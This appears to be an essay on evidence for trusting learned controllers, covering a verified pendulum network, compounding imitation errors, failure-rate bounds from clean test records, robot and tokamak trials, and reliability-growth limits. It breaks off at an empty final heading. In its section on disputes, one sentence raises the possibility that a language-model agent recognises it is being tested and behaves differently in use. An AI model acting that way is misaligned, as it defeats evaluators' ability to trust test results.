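# Building confidence in learned controllers whose inner workings are not understood

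## Learned controllers and the kinds of evidence about them

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses the actions of a machine or of other software by rules found in training. No engineer wrote those rules, and in general nobody can read them off the finished network. Roboticists also call such a program a policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and check learned robot behaviour, names household assistants, driverless cars and medical assistants among the roles now coming within reach of such robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by specialists in software verification and robotics, lists driverless cars, domestic robots, space exploration and nuclear decommissioning among the areas where autonomous machines already work.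 It also says that the problem of assuring such systems "remains unresolved". A language model that works as an agent, issuing commands on a computer and reading the results, is also a learned controller.

### A pendulum held upright

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small machine. Take a rod hinged at its lower end, with a weight at the top and a motor at the hinge. Left alone, it falls over. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the write-up of a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, include this pendulum among their twelve test problems. Its equation of motion is

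θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ̇)/(mL²)

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ the speed at which that angle changes, θ̈ its acceleration, T the motor's torque, m the mass, L the length, c the friction and g the strength of gravity. With the competition's values (m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0, g = 1) it shrinks to θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The pendulum is the plant, meaning the physical system or environment that the controller acts on. The controller receives the pendulum's angle and speed twenty times a second and returns a torque each time. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the torque changes the angle, and the new angle is part of the controller's next input.

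The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the controller is meant to work. Here the pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright (roughly 57 to 67 degrees), turning at no more than 0.2 radians per second, with no friction and no wind. For a car, the domain would cover roads, speeds and weather. A specification is a precise statement of what the controller must or must never do. The pendulum's specification requires only that the angle stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. A failure is a run inside the operating domain that breaks the specification, and the failure rate is the probability of failure per run, hour or mile under stated conditions.

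Specifications can be much richer than this. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must at some point reach the break room. Logical operators for "always" and "eventually" turn these requirements into a formula that a computer can check.

### Rules written by hand and rules found in training

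An engineer who designs a controller by hand starts from the equation. Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the simplest sensible controller pushes back in proportion to the lean and the speed: T = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇. Putting that into the equation gives

θ̈ = −(8k₁ − 2)θ − 8k₂θ̇

which describes a damped spring, and so a pendulum that settles upright, whenever k₁ is above 1/4 and k₂ is above 0. The engineer can also see how much there is to spare. With k₁ = 1/2, the motor could lose anything short of half its strength before the pendulum fell. Control engineers call this kind of slack a stability margin. The two usual ones, as MathWorks' *Stability Analysis* defines them, are the gain margin and the phase margin: how far the strength or the timing of the loop's response can shift before stability is lost.

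A network can replace the formula. In *OVERT*, a method for proving such loops safe, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used a network for the same pendulum with two inputs, two layers of 25 units and a single output. The competition's network has the same two layers of 25, according to *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), another paper on verification. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if not. The *OVERT* network has 751 of these weights and constants, which a training program, rather than an engineer, sets in one of two main ways.

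One way to train a controller is to have it imitate an expert. Sidrane and colleagues used a classical controller as the expert, recorded the torques it chose on runs from different starting states, and trained a network to reproduce them, a method called behaviour cloning. The expert can also be a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller using a score instead of an expert. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) scored each step of a simulated pendulum at −θ² − 0.1θ̇² − 0.001T². A perfect step scores zero, and leaning, swinging or pushing hard lowers the score. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple training loop for a pendulum on a moving cart. The network outputs the two parameters of a bell curve, and the program draws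 the next push at random from that curve. When the pendulum leaves the permitted range, the run stops, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to make pushes followed by high reward more likely, then starts a new run. The widths of the network's layers were an arbitrary choice.

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, draw the same contrast with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The traditional version uses a model to predict the motion of both cars and picks its command accordingly. The learned version tries actions, observes the results and updates itself, without an explicit model. That is a large part of its appeal, because good models take a lot of work to build and some plants cannot be modelled. But without a model, the engineer has no equations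 from which to calculate a stability margin. Gain and phase margins are in any case tools for linear control, as Nguyen and Boskovic point out about controllers that adjust themselves in use in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, and a network is not linear. An engineer can calculate a margin from the network's response to tiny disturbances around upright, but it holds only near that point.

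### What is known about a trained network

In one sense, everything about this controller is known, and very few engineered objects are as open to inspection. Anyone with the file can print all 751 weights, look up the training procedure and the data, and calculate the torque for any angle and speed to the last decimal place.

Engineers still lack a shorter description of the rule that the weights implement, which would let them predict the torque without running the network. They also lack any statement about how the controller behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. A black-box test, which looks only at inputs and behaviour, shows what happens in one run from one starting state, and even this pendulum has infinitely many starting states. Black-box testing is still common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews a family of methods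 that test a system this way in a simulator.

A controller can score consistently well in random tests and still fail from some starting states. Cyranka and colleagues trained a network with layers of 400 and 300 units to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. In a simulator with finer time steps than the one used in training, it averaged 761 points over 100 random starts, with a standard deviation of only 18. An automated search in the same simulator then found a start from which the cart kept gaining speed. The search ignored the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track.

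Being able to read a control rule does not guarantee knowing how it will behave in a loop, and a readable rule can do worse than an opaque network. On the simpler pendulum, Cyranka and colleagues compared a network with a readable one-line formula from earlier work. Under the training simulator, the two scored almost the same, −149 for the network and −150 for the formula. Under a slightly different method of stepping the simulation forward, the network scored −138 and the formula −703. Cyranka and colleagues also proved, with computer assistance, that under the formula the simulated pendulum can repeat one motion forever and never come to rest upright. The networks did better, though they too were "not entirely robust".

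### Why small errors grow

Everett (2021) stresses in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that in a feedback loop, the network's outputs influence its inputs at the next step. This is not true of a program that labels separate photographs, where a mistake on one has no influence on the next. Near upright, an uncorrected lean of the pendulum above doubles about every half second. If the network pushes a little too weakly, the angle will be larger a moment later, perhaps one that was rare in its training data, and the network's error there may be larger again. Engineers call this compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of it back to Pomerleau's work of 1988, at the start of imitation learning.

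In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied controllers that learn only from recorded demonstrations. They assumed that the plant is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, and that the expert's behaviour is smooth and free of randomness. They proved that even under these conditions, there are cases in which any smooth, non-random imitator makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

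The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, and too few demonstrations to show which of the two the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants but would copy the expert poorly. Any controller that copies the expert well destabilises one of the plants, and small errors then multiply. In a simulation of one such plant, sending no commands or random ones gave larger errors at first than the learned controllers did. Those errors did not accumulate, though, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned controller.

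This result describes the worst case, which can sometimes be avoided. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew much less when the controller committed to short sequences of four or eight actions at a time, a common practice in robotics, and they proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit the errors. The theorem does not cover controllers that practise on the plant during training and so meet the consequences of their own mistakes. It also does not apply to discrete choices such as words or chess moves, where earlier theory shows that errors grow polynomially at worst. Still, a close match to the expert on recorded data is weak evidence about a controller of physical machinery, so the closed loop itself needs to be examined.

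### Meeting the specification and being fit for use

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its real use. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, one tool verified the pendulum's network in 4.1 seconds. The result covers every starting state in the stated range, which sampling could not do. But the specification ends one second after the start, so a network that dropped the pendulum in the third second would pass. The model also sets gravity to 1, whereas on Earth it is about 9.8 metres per second squared. An engineer with a real pendulum would therefore still have most of the validation to do.

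People can also make mistakes when they translate an intended requirement into a formula. Sidrane and colleagues describe their pendulum requirement as an angle above about −15 degrees, or −0.2167 radians, but −0.2167 radians is about −12.4 degrees. The mistake is harmless here because the formula is stricter than the description. If the formula had been looser, a correct proof would have covered a weaker requirement than the one intended.

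*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a more practical case, in which engineers checked a robotic arm for grasping space debris against 20 written requirements, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits.

### Five sources of confidence and three disputes

Engineers have proposed five sources of confidence in a controller whose rules nobody can read. A long record of runs without failure gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. Tests aimed at the situations most likely to make the controller fail can provide stronger evidence than a large number of easy tests. A mathematical proof covers every state in a specified set, including states that nobody tested. Studying the network's internals might reveal the rule itself, or enough of it to predict what the controller will do in new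 conditions. Finally, a simpler, trusted component that monitors the controller and overrides it when necessary could make trust in the network unnecessary. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers much the same range of methods, including the search for failures, estimation of their probability, reachability analysis, explainability and runtime monitoring. In practice, developers combine these methods, often within a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

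People who favour different items on this list mostly agree on the calculations but disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether a good record still applies after the software changes or the machine moves to a new city or climate. If it does not, a million uneventful miles may be evidence only about a controller that is no longer in use. The second is whether the simulator or mathematical model matches the real machine, since every proof about a closed loop and every simulated test relies on some description of the plant. The third is whether the controller behaves in use as it did in the test. This is hardly a concern for a pendulum, because the network receives only an angle and a speed, neither of which would mark the run as a trial. A language-model agent, however, reads text about its situation and may be able to tell from it that it is being tested.

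## The case for relying on a long record of successful tests

The simplest source of confidence in a learned controller is its record. Engineers run it many times in the conditions where it will be used, count the failures, and use the count to decide whether to trust it. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, because they had seen it work in a great many patients. Engineers don't need to know what the weights mean to use this method, so it applies equally to a network with 751 weights and to one with billions.

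People also come to trust some conventional software this way. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) mentions process-control software that is widely used across Europe although its makers did not follow IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics. It also mentions a project to define when such software counts as "proven in use".

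Human drivers are a less straightforward precedent. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that a short driving test is enough for people because licensing also relies on a minimum age, supervised instruction, compulsory insurance and long experience of how human abilities develop. Nobody has comparable experience with driving software, so its own record has to be much longer than a driving test.

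### The zero-failure bound

How much longer is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record would take extraordinary luck. The zero-failure bound is the highest p still compatible with the record at a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, the tester solves

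(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is very nearly e^(−pn), so pn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and 30,000 show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of runs needed for the second claim to 46,000. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate these figures, along with the equivalent for machines that run continuously. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour takes 300,000 hours without failure, which is about 34 years for one machine or one year for 34 machines. Airliners must meet far lower failure rates, which raise further problems.

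A single failure does not ruin the case, but it makes it more expensive. The tester now adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If a controller fails once in n test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its failure rate satisfies pn ≈ 4.74. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 47,000 runs, instead of the 30,000 needed with no failures. With two failures, it takes about 63,000.

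The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, 30,000 runs without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time. To say that the rate is *probably* below 1 in 10,000, the assessor also needs to judge how likely different failure rates were before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 is also about 95%.

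Running this many tests is practical when the task is short. The pendulum's specification covers one second, so 30,000 runs take eight hours and twenty minutes, not counting resets. If a robot's task takes five minutes, the same number of runs takes 2,500 hours.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The calculation's accuracy depends on four assumptions: the runs are independent, they come from the same mix of conditions as real use, the controller stays the same throughout, and the testers notice every failure.

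Independence requires that nothing carries over from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of the Linux kernel, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to feed its random-number generator, so one session can affect the next. The pendulum's network meets this requirement better because it has no memory. But successive steps within a run depend on each other, so the whole run, from reset to reset, has to count as one trial.

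Differences between the conditions in the record and those at a new site cause more trouble. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records usually leave this mode out. If the combination turns up once in every thousand inputs at a new customer's site, the failure rate there is at least 1 in 1,000, however long the clean record. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Its earlier record had depended on GPS signals being available, which nobody had listed as a condition.

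Ladkin and Littlewood conclude from such cases that past and future inputs must have an identical distribution, and they doubt that anyone could show this for something like an operating system, where the same long sequence of inputs almost never occurs twice. This seems too strict, because a tester does not need the same inputs to recur if past and future runs are random draws from the same source, just as a pollster does not need to meet the same voters again on election day. Their doubt is reasonable for logs that somebody happened to keep, because nobody controlled how those runs came about. It is less reasonable for a planned trial in which the tester draws the starting conditions at random.

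Even then, the bound limits how often failures happen but does not rule them out. A hundred clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so a controller could pass them all and still have a failing start like the one Cyranka and colleagues' search found.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers also have to fix the length of the trial, or a rule for ending it, before they see any results. If a controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run, a team that restarts its count after every failure will get 30,000 clean runs in a row after about 190,000 runs on average. That streak is worthless as evidence, because any controller that sometimes succeeds would eventually produce one.

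A milder version of this mistake looks reasonable. The team plans 30,000 runs and, when one failure turns up, extends the trial to 47,000. Each number is correct for a trial of that length planned in advance. With both, however, a controller that fails once in 10,000 runs has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A valid two-stage plan needs more runs. Accepting the controller after 34,000 runs without a failure, or after 54,000 with one, keeps that probability below 5%.

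Robotics teams face this problem most often when they compare two controllers. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that a typical evaluation has only 10 to 60 trials, because people must reset the scene each time, and that the results arrive one by one. When the two controllers look close, a team may add a few trials and run the statistics again. If the controllers are equally good, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run at five evenly spaced points as results accumulate, will wrongly show a difference about 14% of the time.

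Sequential testing allows the evaluator to look at every result without this drawback. In Snyder and colleagues' version, the evaluator first fixes the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of a false verdict. After each pair of trials, a rule computed in advance determines whether to declare the new controller better, declare the old one better, or continue, based only on the number of trials so far and each controller's number of successes. The rule is computed to make the set of combinations of these numbers that end the test as large as possible while keeping the total risk of a false verdict, over all the looks, within the limit. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a verdict. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

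### Robots at a kitchen table

Toyota Research Institute has done this kind of testing on an unusually large scale. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take in camera images, the positions of two robot arms and a written instruction, and output arm movements. They trained these "large behaviour models" on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering hundreds of tasks. They then tested whether such a model with some extra training on one task does better than a network trained only on that task. The tasks included setting a breakfast table and coring and slicing an apple.

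Each controller ran 50 times per real task and 200 times per simulated task in each set of conditions, for a total of 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the operator did not know which controller was running. Every controller had one turn at each starting arrangement of objects, in random order, so that a change in the afternoon light could not favour one of them. Between turns, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image.

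Even so, the trials could detect only large differences. With 50 runs, the 95% interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so a robot that succeeds 25 times out of 50 could have a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Narrowing the interval to two points would take nearly 10,000 runs. The large model with extra training was compared with the single-task network on 16 simulated tasks from the large model's original training. It was significantly better on 3 tasks in normal conditions, and on 10 when the team changed things such as lighting, textures and camera positions. It was worse on one task in each condition. When the tasks were pooled, its advantage was clear in both conditions. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers use smaller samples and may be measuring noise.

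These trials compare controllers and provide little evidence about safety. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for a success rate of about half, because differences between controllers are easiest to see at that rate. Even 50 successes in 50 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

The study also shows how hard the bound's assumptions are to meet, even for a careful team. A second group rechecked about 27% of the real runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those. Errors of that size hardly matter when success rates are near 50%, but they are too large to support a claim that a robot fails once in a thousand runs. After the trials, Barreiros and colleagues found a coding error in how they had scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real-world trials would have cost too much, so they checked the corrected model on a smaller set of simulated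 tasks. It performed much the same in normal conditions and better in altered ones. Their intervals also describe particular trained networks, and another training run on the same data could have produced a better or worse one.

A follow-up, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), compared 89 controllers over 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 real ones, an average of about 32 real runs per controller. Simulated runs are much easier to collect, but they are evidence about the robot only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

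### Plasma in a magnetic field

Test records are much shorter in fusion research because each real run is so expensive. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Operators normally use several separate hand-designed controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced these with a single network in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained it entirely in a simulator, then used it without further adjustment on the centre's tokamak, TCV. The network read 92 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

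In each experiment, a traditional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. In the basic test, the network raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and brought it back. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres that Degrave and colleagues considered reasonable. Other networks trained in the same way produced more unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

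This was a striking demonstration that the method can work, but it was hardly a track record. The repeatability check was one pair of experiments with the same controller, which performed similarly until one experiment received external heating. At 95% confidence, two successful runs rule out only failure rates above 78%. The thousands of voltage commands in a run can't be counted as separate successes, because each one depends on the state in which earlier commands left the plasma.

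Later work has extended the idea to other machines. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to reduce the risk of an instability that can end a run. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applied learned magnetic control to the same machine. The EXL-50U tokamak in China has a longer series of tests. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a network take over control of the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges (single runs of a tokamak). The network held the plasma stable whenever it was in control. In seven representative discharges, its average error was mostly 1 to 5 millimetres, about as good as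 the conventional controller's, and it drove the coils less hard.

Ten discharges without a failure put an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. In a recent series of 251 discharges on the same machine, about 29% ended because vertical control was lost. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the network controlled only part of each discharge, but they show how little ten runs can establish. Conventional feedback is still standard on most tokamaks, according to Xing and colleagues.

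Learned controllers have no record on the largest machines. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes a controller trained for a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. The controller's basic accuracy test used 100 pairs of targets, with one simulated run for each pair.

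### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

The only way to collect a long record is often to put the controller into use, which is what the record was supposed to justify. Koopman and Wagner describe this problem for driverless cars. They imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded driving data and 10 billion simulated miles based on that data. A kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recorded data. If there are a thousand such kinds of event, several hundred will be missing from the data, yet a fleet in service will meet one of the thousand about every 100,000 miles.

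Under an approach called "positive trust balance", a developer deploys self-driving cars once it reasonably expects them to be safe, then uses experience in service to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The developer does as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is feasible, follows established engineering standards, and may begin with a small pilot fleet. Once cars are on the road, the developer investigates near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are usually far more common and reveal problems sooner and with less harm.

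One objection is that the public bears the risk while the developer learns. Koopman and Wagner accept that the arrangement depends on a strong safety culture, and they warn developers against setting low standards at launch in the expectation that updates will fix the bugs. Each fix also creates a statistical problem, because it changes the controller whose record is accumulating.

Staged deployment can also be quantified. In 2022 Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini formalised a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation so far gives a lower bound on the probability of getting through a further, limited stretch without failure. That bound determines how far the fleet may grow. The result depends heavily on what the assessor could justify believing at the start. An assessor who considered every failure rate equally likely, and then saw n clean runs, should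 expect the next n to be clean with a probability of only about one half. For 99%, the next stage could add only about 1% to the total so far. But if the way engineers built the system gave the assessor good grounds for 90% confidence that it practically never fails, then after n clean runs the probability that the next n are also clean is at least 97%, whatever the assessor believes about the other 10%. Doubling the exposure at each stage then starts to look defensible. However, the 90% confidence has to rest on evidence other than the record, and it is hard to say what that evidence would be for a network whose rules nobody can read.

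### Records with missing detail

Staged deployment relies on logs from ordinary use, which are often less complete than those from a planned trial. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined logs that record that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior belief that fits what the assessor can justify, and asked how much failure-free operation would support 95% confidence in the monitor.

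Recording the type of failure made a difference only once the monitor had failed. In one case, the monitor failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who recorded the type of failure then needed roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who treated all failures alike needed about a thousand times fewer, and so would have declared the monitor safe far too early, even though the method was designed to be cautious.

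With less background evidence, the gap became infinite. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor might never miss a danger, then one missed danger could mean that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes can restore the lost confidence. When the types are not in the log, Salako and Muhammad recommend working through every combination that could have occurred and reporting the lowest confidence.

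They also tested the assumption of independence by allowing each outcome to depend on the one before. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rose at first as clean decisions accumulated, then fell towards zero. Extremely long clean stretches can come from easy conditions that persist, so beyond some point they are better evidence about the conditions than about the monitor. This result is a worst case with illustrative numbers. When the assessor had little doubt about independence, the simple calculation stayed close to the cautious one for longer.

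All of these results take the labels in the log as correct, which is a strong assumption. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, no one can tell from the log whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in simulation, and may get it wrong.

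## The case that testing cannot show very low failure rates

Testing works well when a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 is good enough. Passenger aircraft need far lower rates. Under American guidance, civil airliners should have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could cause one.

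In the same year, two NASA engineers argued that testing cannot show that software meets such a requirement. Their argument treats the program as a black box, so it applies equally to neural networks and handwritten code.

### More than a million years on test

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average time μ until the first one, the probability of a failure within 10 hours is 1 − e^(−10/μ). Setting this equal to 10⁻⁹ gives

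μ = −10 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

A tester who ran one copy until it failed would wait 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, to 114,000 years for ten copies and 114 years for 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one failure per 10 billion hours would take three times as long, even if nothing failed during the test, or about 3.4 million years for a single copy.

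### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

Developers usually fix the faults they find, so the program should improve during the test. Engineers can use reliability growth models to try to take advantage of this. They run the program until it fails, repair it and run it again. They then fit a curve to the record of failures and use it to predict the failure rate after the latest repair, without testing the repaired program from scratch.

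Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected by removing bugs one at a time from six programs. In the first program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage to 0.00077 at the sixth. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair cutting the rate by a factor of about four. A system that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 during a 10-hour flight, so keeping the probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ for the whole flight requires a rate per input below 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 bugs were removed. The 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the average time to find the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

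Extrapolation therefore shortens the first program's test by a factor of only about three, and even this assumes that a line fitted to six points continues for another eleven powers of ten.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The rest are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor has to watch the repaired program for a long time before trusting it.

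Repairs are harder still in a neural network. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which argues for statistical testing of AI systems, points out that engineers can't adjust the parameters to remove a particular bug, because they don't know where in the network the computation went wrong. They can add the failing case to the training data and retrain, but this may change many weights and alter the network's behaviour on other inputs.

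Growth models can still describe the overall trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, which are when a human driver takes over from the car (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). They concluded that the forecasts, once corrected for the models' past errors, could help a company plan its tests. But they warned against treating fewer disengagements as proof of greater safety, because drivers may trust the software more as it improves and become slower to take over when they should.

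### Systems that escape the argument

The million-year figure depends on how often the system acts. In Butler and Finelli's analysis, the expected test time is

RKt/P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in service, t the length of the flight in hours and P the allowed probability of failure. With R at a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days. An emergency shutdown system that acts only on rare demands could therefore be tested to this standard, provided that testers can present the demands much faster than they arise in service. Most learned controllers, including those for the pendulum and the tokamak, act far too often for this.

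Cheaper computing is another possible way to get enough test hours. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, on 10,000 machines at once, completes 10 billion hours in about six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper. The weak point is then the test itself, including the program that decides whether each answer was correct. If there is a 1% chance that this program overlooks some dangerous kind of failure, more simulated hours will not reduce that chance.

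In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini explained that they had not set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, below which nobody could support a claim, though later writers often credited them with one. They had argued that every kind of evidence can support claims only down to some failure rate, which depends on the system and the budget. They considered the original message still valid and noted that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the earlier Sizewell B plant.

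### Several programs voting

Hardware engineers achieve very low failure rates by combining several ordinary components. In principle, software engineers could do the same by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking a majority vote on their outputs. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million executions. The vote fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same execution, which happens about 3 times in 10¹² executions if their errors are independent. At one execution a second, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and no test has to run longer than it takes to measure a rate of one in a million.

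If their failures are not independent, the same three versions could fail together as often as about once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli showed that a test cannot establish whether failures are independent at very low failure rates. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

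John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team. Networks trained on the same data probably share hard inputs too.

### What to expect after a clean period

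Littlewood and Strigini also considered what an assessor should believe after a test without failures. Suppose that the assessor starts with no reason to favour any failure rate λ over another. After u hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives the rates the probability density u·e^(−λu), which favours low rates more strongly as u grows. A system with rate λ gets through v more hours with probability e^(−λv). Averaging over all the rates gives

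∫ e^(−λv) · u·e^(−λu) dλ = u/(u + v)

When v equals u, the result is one half, the same chance that limits staged deployment. A controller must therefore run for a billion hours without failure before we can give it an even chance of running another billion without failure.

An assessor who has good reasons for optimism can start with more confidence in the system, but nearly all of the final confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor needs to conclude from a thousand-hour test that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. One starting belief that leads to this conclusion already puts that chance at 46% before the test begins, so a thousand hours without failure add only four percentage points.

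The developer's track record may be a reason for optimism. If a company's last ten products all met a requirement, and the assessor had no opinion about the company beforehand, the next product has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting it. Even this figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could measure such resemblance for software.

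Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by leaving software out of the numerical requirement and asking for good development practice instead. Some engineers have since defended this policy with arguments like Littlewood and Strigini's, but Littlewood and Strigini themselves disagreed with it, because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They wrote that the public benefits from knowing if an honest calculation shows only limited grounds for confidence in a flight control system.

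### Miles needed for driverless cars

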